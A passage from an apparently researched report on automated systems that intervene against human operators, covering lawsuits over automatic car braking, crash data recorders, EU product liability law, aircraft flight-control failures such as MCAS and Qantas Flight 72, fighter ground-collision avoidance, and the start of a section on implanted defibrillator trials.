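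The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and a vehicle behind might hit it. Nearly all the stationary-object alerts that researchers checked from the Virginia Tech trucks were false, which supports this point. But it is a weak objection to geofencing or a driver-monitoring camera. If a geofence malfunctions, the driver has to steer without help, which is much less harmful than stopping in traffic.

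The federation also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that carmakers will abandon safety technology if installing one feature exposes them to liability for not installing others. The first point is relevant to both tests of a defect. The warning about incentives is less convincing after *Varela*, because a carmaker that leaves the technology out may also be sued.

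In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million.

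In 2026, another jury cleared a manufacturer sued over a missing safety system. The family of someone killed by a Daimler truck argued that the truck should have had automatic pedestrian braking. *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America* (2026), an account by Daimler's lawyers, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, says that the family had planned to seek $365 million but asked for $60 million after the judge dismissed their claim for punitive damages. Daimler argued that no law required such a system, that the driver and the person who died had been negligent, and that tests showed pedestrian braking would not have prevented the collision.

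The test results were enough to decide the case if the jury accepted them, since a maker does not cause a death by leaving out a system that would not have prevented it. But the lawyers' account does not show which argument persuaded the jurors. At the time, NHTSA was investigating Daimler because its trucks braked too readily.

### Owners who say they overpaid

Owners in ten states sued Nissan in 2020 for breach of warranty, fraud, unjust enrichment and violations of state consumer laws. Sutton (2024), the chief judge of a federal appeals court, explained in *In re Nissan North America, Inc. Litigation* that the cars' radar could misread the road on curves and slopes. A trial judge had let the owners in each state sue as a class, which matters because few people would sue alone over part of the price of a car.

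The appeals court vacated that decision. A class needs at least one important question that a court can answer for every member "in one stroke," but Nissan had changed its software in 2018 and again in 2019. By August 2022, about 63% of owners had the 2019 version, and owners of updated cars had filed fewer warranty claims. The owners' expert blamed the radar that all the cars shared, but he had not tested any cars with the latest software.

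Sutton also required the trial judge to examine each claim under each state's law. In Pennsylvania, a warranty claim may depend on whether the fault ever appeared, and many owners had never had a false activation. Illinois consumer fraud law protects only buyers whom the seller actually deceived, so a buyer who never saw Nissan's statements, or didn't believe them, might have no claim.

The court did not decide whether the brakes were defective. But under its reasoning, a partial fix can help a carmaker in court, because owners with different software may no longer be able to sue together. Nissan and the owners reached a settlement in principle in October 2025 (Field, 2025, *Nissan, Drivers Reach Deal To End Faulty Brake Claims*).

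A similar suit against Honda reached a jury. In *Kathleen A. Cadena, et al. v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc* (2024), Judge Michael Fitzgerald of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California allowed owners of 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords to sue as classes, reasoning that a fault in the software would affect every car with the system. In the Nissan case, different software versions had divided the owners.

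The Honda owners claimed that they had overpaid for their cars, so they did not need to show that each car had braked wrongly. Their experts designed a survey in which people choose among cars with different features, prices and disclosed faults. The experts could use those choices to estimate how much less buyers would have paid if they had known about the braking. Honda objected that real car buying is more complicated, but the judge rejected the objection because other courts had accepted such surveys in car cases.

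The owners also had an internal Honda specification that called any false positives "unacceptable." No automatic brake could meet that standard if it were taken literally, and a system designed to meet it would miss nearly every real danger. The specification is better evidence of what Honda was aiming for than of what a reasonable buyer should expect.

The classes that went to trial covered more than 100,000 drivers (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*). Honda's victory was less complete than some headlines suggested. Jurors rejected the contract claims from California and New York but deadlocked on a claim under California consumer law (Daily Journal, 2026, *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action*).

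Honda was right to argue at trial that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective, because every intervention threshold produces some errors. But that argument doesn't establish how many errors are too many, and NHTSA has not given a number either.

Honda faces other claims. In February 2025 a judge dismissed some warranty claims because the owners had not said they gave Honda a chance to make repairs (Bloomberg Law, *Honda Trims Claims in Automatic Brake System Defect Class Action*, 2025). In November a judge let some claims proceed because people who leased their cars did not have full access to the manual (Field, *Honda Must Face Lawsuit Over Alleged Brake Defects*, 2025). That ruling weakens the common defense that the manual warned drivers of the system's limits.

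Owners have also sued Tesla. *Tesla Hit with Class Action Over Alleged Sudden Braking Defect* describes a suit filed in California in August 2022. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla fails to get "phantom braking" case dismissed* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Illinois dismissed two warranty claims but kept a claim that Tesla had concealed phantom braking from buyers. That claim relies on the same Illinois law that Sutton discussed, so the owners may still find it hard to sue as a class.

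The Australian suit began in February 2025. Robbie (2025), in *Tesla facing class action over 'phantom braking'*, reported that owners accused Tesla of selling cars it knew were defective and of misrepresenting their automation and range. According to TechRound, the suit covers people who bought or leased a Model 3 or Model Y between May 2021 and February 2025, and claims that each buyer paid a premium for technology that did not work as advertised.

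None of these suits compensates the people most at risk from false activations. An owner who wins recovers part of the car's price, but a driver who rear-ends the car has to bring a separate claim.

### The driver behind

In many US states, courts presume that a driver who runs into the back of another vehicle was negligent. The driver can rebut this presumption, for instance with evidence that the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly where nobody would expect it to. In *Cevallos v. Rideout* (2012), the Florida Supreme Court confirmed that the following driver may recover damages if the driver ahead was also negligent.

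The presumption is reasonable because a driver who keeps a safe distance should be able to stop even if the car ahead brakes because of a false activation. Suppose that two cars are traveling at 60 mph, both can brake equally hard, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the following driver needs a gap of about 40 meters to avoid a collision. A gap of two seconds, or 54 meters, should therefore be enough, but a driver only one second behind will hit the car.

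However, the presumption covers only the two drivers, not the machine. When a car brakes by itself although the road ahead is clear, its driver may have done nothing wrong, so the driver behind has to sue the maker and prove a defect. Avnish Dalal, who hit the stopped truck on Interstate 285, had an easier case against the trucking company because its driver had failed to cancel the braking, and recorder data supported this. The jury still assigned part of the fault to Dalal.

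### Proving what the brakes did

Nearly all new US cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets the agency's rules, although manufacturers are not required to install one.

The recorder holds recent data temporarily and saves it only when triggered. Under the US rules, the usual trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or about 1.5 g. Tires on a dry road can slow a car at only about 1 g, so even the hardest braking will not reach that level. If a car stops for no reason and two vehicles behind it collide with each other, the first car's recorder will probably save nothing.

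Even when another vehicle hits the braking car, the record may not show whether the driver or the machine braked. The recorder must capture the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brakes were on before the impact, but it need not record what applied them. The older requirement is only two readings a second, so many false activations as brief as those in the Virginia Tech trucks would fall between readings.

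Gaps in the record are just as serious when a system fails to intervene. A record showing that the brakes were not applied does not establish whether the system failed to detect the obstacle, detected it and decided not to act, or was switched off.

In December 2024 NHTSA decided to require ten readings a second over 20 seconds, instead of two a second over five, starting in September 2027. It expected the longer record to capture events such as a car running a stop sign. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the cost of redesigning hardware. A committee of the engineering society SAE said that recording 20 seconds would invade drivers' privacy and include actions unrelated to the crash.

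In November 2025 NHTSA proposed delaying the new recorder rule. A quarter of each maker's vehicles with recorders would have to comply from September 2028, rising to all of them in September 2031. The agency did not propose shortening the recording. The rule would help investigators detect brief braking, but it would not change what triggers a recording or require recorders to show whether the automated system had braked.

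A car's other computers may store more. NHTSA asked American Honda for all logs of braking events from any system in the vehicle, according to the company's response. An injured driver can demand such data from a maker only by going to court, and even then getting it may be slow. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla said it could not find important data, which a hacker working for the claimants then recovered from the car's computer, *The Washington Post* reported in 2025. In the Australian case, Tesla had produced only 2,000 documents after eight months. The judge warned that the company could expect "a really bad time" if it did not cooperate, according to *Australian judge criticises Tesla for 'gobsmacking' slow progress in class action lawsuit* (Kaye, 2026).

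### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this problem. It applies to products that makers put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older cars remain under the 1985 directive, which requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

The new directive treats software as a product, both when built into a car and when supplied separately. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defense will no longer work if the defect came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, a carmaker can be liable if it updates its braking software and the change makes its cars fail to brake for pedestrians.

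The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. A car's sudden stop on an empty road might count as such a malfunction, but the claimant would still need a witness or a video to show that the road was empty.

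Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the maker has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This could help people harmed when AEB fails to intervene, since its purpose is to prevent damage. But the test is still how much safety people are entitled to expect, so not every missed intervention is a defect. A car is also not defective merely because a better one exists, which would make a claim like Varela's harder.

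Unlike the jury in *Benavides*, the directive does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim because someone else, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the crash. A company in Tesla's position could therefore owe all $129 million in compensation and would itself have to recover any share from the driver. But a court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault, so an injured driver who was following too closely behind a car that braked in error may still lose part of it.

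Owners whose only loss is that they overpaid for a defective product cannot claim under the directive, because it covers death, injury, lost data and damage to other property, but not the product itself. They would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Public opinion can influence verdicts because jurors are members of the public. Awad and colleagues published a later version of their shared-driving experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. One driver was in control and the other could intervene, and the researchers varied which was human and which was a machine.

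The pattern was the same as in the earlier version. Participants put more blame on a driver who wrongly intervened, whether human or machine. But when a human and a machine had both failed to prevent the crash, participants blamed the machine less.

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too mildly to faulty automation in cars when people share control with it. They warned that juries might therefore fail to hold these cars to a high enough standard, and suggested that federal law might have to set the standard instead.

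*Benavides* supports this only in part. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, as the experiments would predict, but its award of $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla was harsh. Jurors hear days of evidence about what a company knew and how it designed its product, whereas participants in the experiments read a short description of a crash and rated blame without awarding money. One verdict also cannot show what juries usually do.

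Later experiments had different results. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations, even when those situations were harder for a machine. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du found that people also judged automation and its creators more harshly when a human shared the driving.

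Neither study repeats the original experiments exactly, and Liu and Du's result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to excuse machines. The milder judgment that Awad and colleagues found may depend on the scenario including a human who also clearly failed.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems may take the blame for failures over which they had little control. She compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its makers.

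The clearest road example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

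Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had chosen to accept more missed interventions in return for fewer wrongful ones, and it expected her to intervene when the system failed to.

The civil verdicts over missed interventions fit Elish's idea less well. McGee received most of the fault in *Benavides*, but he was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, so he had far more control than the people she describes. Tesla also owes a very large sum unless its appeal succeeds. Daimler did persuade a jury to clear it after blaming the driver and the person who died, but if its tests were sound, the missing system was never to blame.

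Official investigators can also look beyond the person operating the machine. When Lisa Bowen's car failed to slow on the M25, the coroner traced the failure to the design of its anti-lock brakes.

Elish's idea may fit wrongful interventions best, although the person blamed is usually in another vehicle. A driver who hits a car that braked for no reason did not choose that car's braking system and could not have switched it off. The law presumes that the rear driver was negligent, and the recorder in the car ahead may not show that the system applied the brakes. If the rear driver's insurer accepts fault and pays, nobody has a reason to examine the other car's software, and its maker may never learn of the crash.

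## What happened when aircraft systems overrode their pilots?

When an airliner's computers act wrongly, investigators can usually find out what happened because the plane's recorders cover the whole flight. Accident agencies publish their findings even if nobody sues, and aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may occur. NHTSA has not set such limits for false activations in cars. Aircraft therefore provide some of the best evidence on wrongful interventions, including two that killed everyone on board.

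### How MCAS overpowered two crews

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

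Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted farther forward, changed how the airplane handled with its nose high. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down.

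A pilot raises the nose by pulling back on the control column, but this moves only the smaller elevators attached to the stabilizer. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the stabilizer from moving automatically in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling back. The pilot's most natural response therefore no longer stopped the automatic movement, just as pressing the pedal harder did not help Lisa Bowen.

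The pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds later. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than half of the available nose-down travel. Lion Air's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

Both airplanes also had switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them to land the same airplane safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of Flight 610 did not know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the airplane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. When the motor had power again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

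### How the redesign limits MCAS

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) identified three faults specific to MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing's *737 Updates* describes a limit for each.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
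|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | One sensor | Two sensors that agree |
| Repetition | Could act again each time the pilot corrected it | One activation per event |
| Authority | Repeated activations could exceed what the pilot could counter with the column | Never more than the pilot can counter with the column |

Comparing two sensors makes a wrongful intervention less likely. If they disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so it switches MCAS off, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. This causes more missed interventions, but they do little harm because the airplane can fly without MCAS.

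The threshold formula supports this choice. If a wrongful activation is 100 times as harmful as a missed one, the machine should act only when the probability of danger is above 99%. A single sensor that can fail falls far short of that certainty. The original MCAS had great power and acted on weak evidence, although there was little need for it to act at all.

The limits on repeated activation and on the system's authority reduce the harm from an error that gets past the sensor check. Leeham News stresses that small changes were enough to make a wrongful activation harmless, and treats the second sensor as an extra safeguard. A manufacturer that cannot guarantee its system will act correctly can still limit the damage from an error.

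Boeing says that pilots "will continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time." That ability is more useful than it was in 2018. The Lion Air crew could have switched the motor off, but only if they had worked out what was wrong while struggling to control the airplane. Under the new limit, a pilot can keep control just by pulling back on the column, without understanding the fault.

The FAA also required an alert when the two sensors disagree, one of four design changes listed in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard on the MAX from the start, but because of a software mistake, it worked only on airplanes whose airlines had bought an optional display.

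### False readings on Qantas Flight 72

More sensors do not always prevent such errors. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. Two of its three units for measuring the angle of attack and other flight data were working normally throughout. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how the aircraft's computers came to use false data from the third.

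The flight control computers compared all three angles but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted longer than a second, they rejected the unit altogether. This worked for a unit that failed completely and for a single brief spike in the data.

The computers' check on the data did not work for two brief spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first started the 1.2-second wait but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present just as the wait ended, and the computers accepted it as valid. They averaged a false angle of 50.6 degrees with a true one of 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, which would have meant the airplane was stalling.

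Two protective functions then moved the elevators by a combined 10 degrees to push the nose down. The captain pulled back at once, but for about 1.8 seconds his command had no effect. The forces threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

The computers detected an inconsistency in their own commands, and a second computer took over the elevators. Because it used the same data and the same flawed method as the first, the airplane pitched down again less than three minutes later. This time the captain's commands had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

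The crew also faced constant stall and overspeed warnings, most of them false, that they could not silence. They did not know whether the nose would drop again. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the design flaw could have caused anything worse, because the protective functions had limits that the original MCAS lacked. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps up. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the airplane lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The original MCAS, by contrast, could act repeatedly within minutes of takeoff, when the airplane had little height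 to lose.

The flaw caused one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours. Certification rules allow a "hazardous" failure, the category just below catastrophic, about once in 10 million hours. The ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the permitted range, but because there was only one event, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one in 5 million hours.

For comparison, the better truck system in the Virginia Tech study activated falsely more than 700 times as often per hour. But its single false activation did no harm, whereas the one on Flight 72 injured 119 people. A count of wrongful interventions is of little use unless it separates them by severity.

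### The A320 fix of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. ELACs move the surfaces that control the airplane's pitch and roll.

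The airplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes US investigators' findings.

Airbus quickly suspected the ELAC's newest software, L104. On November 28, it warned airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that solar flares could disturb computers running L104 and, in the worst case, move the elevators enough to overload the airplane's structure. Airlines had to restore the previous version before the next flight. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets might need the fix.

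Each airplane needed about three hours of work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) puts the labor cost at $255 per airplane and estimates that about 550 US airplanes might need the change. These figures leave out the cost of canceled flights and any replacement parts.

European and American regulators both made the fix mandatory 29 days after the incident, far faster than NHTSA's investigation of Honda's brakes. The aviation regulators acted after a single event with no serious injuries because they considered how bad the next one could be, whereas NHTSA seems to give more weight to harm that has already occurred.

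Going back to the old software fixed the fault but removed L104's safety improvements. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements 2024* (2024) shows that L104 was meant to help prevent pilots from losing control by keeping more of the airplane's automatic protections working after other systems failed. Airbus and the regulators therefore accepted some additional missed interventions to prevent a wrongful one. That was probably the right decision, since the improvements matter only after a rare failure, while the new fault could affect an airplane with nothing else wrong.

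The cause is still uncertain. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) points out that airliners normally withstand radiation because several channels check one another. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess. The latest order from the European regulator EASA, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), still bars L104 from the affected airplanes but lets airlines install later approved versions.

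### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

The protections that L104 extended are central to how Airbus designs its airliners. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus's fly-by-wire airplanes, in which computers relay the pilot's commands electronically, have had limits on pitch, bank and structural load. In normal operation, a pilot cannot exceed these limits, however hard he or she pulls on the controls.

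Airways' *Airbus flight laws* explains that on Boeing's fly-by-wire airplanes, starting with the 777, warnings sound and the controls become harder to move near a limit, but the pilot can still exceed it by applying more force. So when the pilot and the computer disagree, the computer has final authority on an Airbus, while the pilot has it on a Boeing.

The 737 MAX shows that a company's design philosophy may not describe every system it builds. The 737 is an older design without full fly-by-wire controls, and its pilots nominally had final authority. But MCAS did more to override its pilots than the stricter Airbus software did on Flight 72, because nobody had limited how often MCAS could activate.

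Hard limits on pilots' commands probably helped in January 2009, when US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York. Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided it onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. He was flying slowly and pulling far back on the stick, which can stall an airplane without these limits. Starting the auxiliary power unit early had kept the limits working. The software also softened his last nose-up commands just before the airplane hit the water, so it may have made the impact harder even as it prevented a stall.

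China Airlines Flight 006 provides a stronger argument for soft limits. In 1985, this Boeing 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The pilots recovered by pulling about 5 G, or five times the force of gravity, which damaged the airplane, but everyone survived. Airbus normally limits pilots to 2.5 G. A hard limit might have made the recovery impossible, although limits on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

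Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* credits these protections with reducing loss-of-control incidents by 90% compared with the previous generation of airliners. Newer airplanes also have better displays and better-trained pilots, so the protections may account for only part of the reduction. Airbus's accident statistics count Boeing's 777 and 787 in the newer generation, so the figure can't show whether hard limits work better than soft ones.

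Hard limits also depend on good data. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, and the computers turned off the stall protection because the readings were no longer reliable. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and the airplane stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Turning off MCAS was the safe choice because the airplane did not need it, but losing stall protection on Flight 447 left confused pilots without help they had reason to expect. L104's improvements included a limit on nose-up pitch in this degraded mode.

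### Fighter jets that wait until the last moment

The US Air Force gave its F-16s the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds when it predicts that the airplane is about to hit the ground. According to Air Combat Command, which operates most of the Air Force's fighters, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the airplane upright, climbs at 5 G and returns control.

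Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives its three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the airplane or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere: pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The order of priorities, which puts the system's purpose last, makes more sense as a way of setting the threshold than as a literal ranking. If the Air Force took it literally, it would never turn the system on, because a system that never acts cannot interfere. As a way of setting the threshold, it means the designers first keep unwanted activations close to zero, and then prevent as many crashes as that allows. Under the threshold formula, by contrast, enough prevented crashes can justify any number of unwanted activations.

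*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* confirms that preventing nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the airplane, and claims that designers can "basically eliminate" these warnings. One likely reason is that pilots will turn off a system they distrust and lose its protection.

The order works well in fighters because Auto GCAS can wait longer than a car's automatic brakes, which must act while the driver may still be able to steer clear. Auto GCAS uses the same maneuver a pilot would, so it can wait until almost the last moment at which any pilot would act. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

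At 250 meters a second in a 30-degree dive, an airplane needs roughly 210 meters of height to pull out at 5 G, but only about 110 at 9 G, the F-16's limit. A pilot willing to pull 9 G could therefore begin almost a second later than one pulling 5 G. But few pilots would plan on a 9 G pull with no height to spare, so most who have waited that long need help.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 F-16s and 12 pilots since September 2014. In one cockpit recording from 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the airplane dived until the system pulled it up. These rescues are much easier to count than the crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents, because the pilot knows about them and the airplane records them.

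AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which gives those figures, does not report the number of unwanted activations. The rescues show that the system works, but not that it has met its first two priorities. Ground collisions are so rare that even infrequent unwanted activations could outnumber rescues. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the service life of over 3,200 F-35s, or about one per million flight hours if each airplane flies 8,000 hours. At that rate, one unwanted activation per 100,000 hours would mean about ten for every airplane saved.

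### Who answered for the 737 MAX

Investigations after the crashes found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds only, where it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, so the agency never assessed the system as a whole. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

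Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major," two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but without the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. The crews on the actual flights had to diagnose the problem amid warnings about a stall and unreliable airspeed. Manufacturers that rely on people to correct a system's errors need to test those people under the conditions in which the system is likely to fail.

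In January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to prosecutors, two of the company's technical pilots had hidden from the FAA that MCAS could now operate at low speeds, so the agency left the system out of its training requirements. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. The company paid about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airline customers that had lost money while the MAX was grounded, $500 million to the victims' relatives and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty.

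Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. He fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well, since he had not designed MCAS or chosen its single sensor. In September 2022, without admitting wrongdoing, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle claims that they had misled investors about the airplane's safety.

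The criminal case against Boeing resumed in 2024. In January, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor.

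In May 2025, the department instead agreed not to prosecute. Boeing committed a further $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' relatives and $455 million for its safety and compliance programs. O'Connor disagreed that dismissing the case was in the public interest, but he concluded that he had little power to refuse and dismissed it in November 2025. Relatives asked a federal appeals court to intervene.

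Boeing also settled most of the families' civil suits. In 2021 it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and those families gave up punitive damages. The first verdict in these cases came in November 2025. The jury only had to decide how much Boeing owed, and it awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

The main proceedings never settled how much control a manufacturer may give an automated system that relies on a single sensor. The criminal charge was about what Boeing had told the FAA, and the civil jury did not have to consider whether the design was defective. If Boeing had disclosed everything about MCAS and the FAA had still approved it, the fraud charge would have had no basis, but the airplane would have been just as dangerous.

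### What followed Flight 72

Qantas Flight 72 led to no criminal case. The ATSB does not assign blame or liability, and it called the crew's response "timely and appropriate." It traced the accident to Airbus's method of filtering data and to a rare fault in a unit made by Northrop Grumman. Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault and then redesigned the filtering method. Northrop Grumman agreed to improve the unit's ability to detect such errors.

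Passengers still had to seek compensation themselves. *QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, links to a December 2011 news report that 150 passengers had won millions of dollars in a settlement with the two companies. A forum post is weak evidence, but a settlement is plausible because the ATSB had found no crew error that the makers could blame.

The MAX's much larger death toll explains part of the difference, as does the way each company handled the flaw. Investigators found no sign that Airbus knew about the problem with two spikes, which peer reviews, tests and simulations in the early 1990s had missed. Boeing knew that MCAS had become more powerful, and two of its employees hid that from the officials who decided what pilots should learn.

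Both MCAS and the Airbus software relied on parts from other companies, which can make it harder to determine who is responsible for a wrongful intervention. After the JetBlue incident, Thales, which makes the ELAC, said that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the software was not its responsibility, according to Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025). Airlines could still fix their airplanes within days because Airbus and the regulators took charge of the whole system without waiting to settle which company was at fault.

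## What do medical trials show about machines that act or block too readily?

Medical researchers can measure how a machine's settings affect survival by randomly assigning patients to different settings and comparing how many die. Accident investigators can explain why an aircraft's computers acted wrongly, but not how many people a different setting would have saved or harmed. Researchers have tested a device that shocks the heart in this way, and they have run a similar trial of hospital software that blocks prescriptions.

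### How an implanted defibrillator decides to act

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device in the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart. It treats two dangerous rhythms of the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver without pumping blood, which can kill within minutes. The patient agrees to the implant but does not decide on each treatment, so every treatment is an override.

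The device measures the time between heartbeats. If the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a set number of beats or seconds, the software checks whether the rhythm comes from the ventricles or from the upper chambers, where a fast rhythm is usually less dangerous. If the rhythm seems to come from the ventricles, the device may first try pacing, a short burst of weak electrical pulses meant to interrupt it. If that fails, the device gives a shock, which is painful if the patient is conscious.

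Doctors can therefore raise the intervention threshold by setting the device to respond only to a higher heart rate or to wait longer before acting. Waiting gives a harmless rhythm time to stop, but it also leaves a patient in fibrillation without blood flow for longer.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Moss and colleagues tested both changes in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. Its 1,500 patients had a high risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

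| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the device acts | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more |
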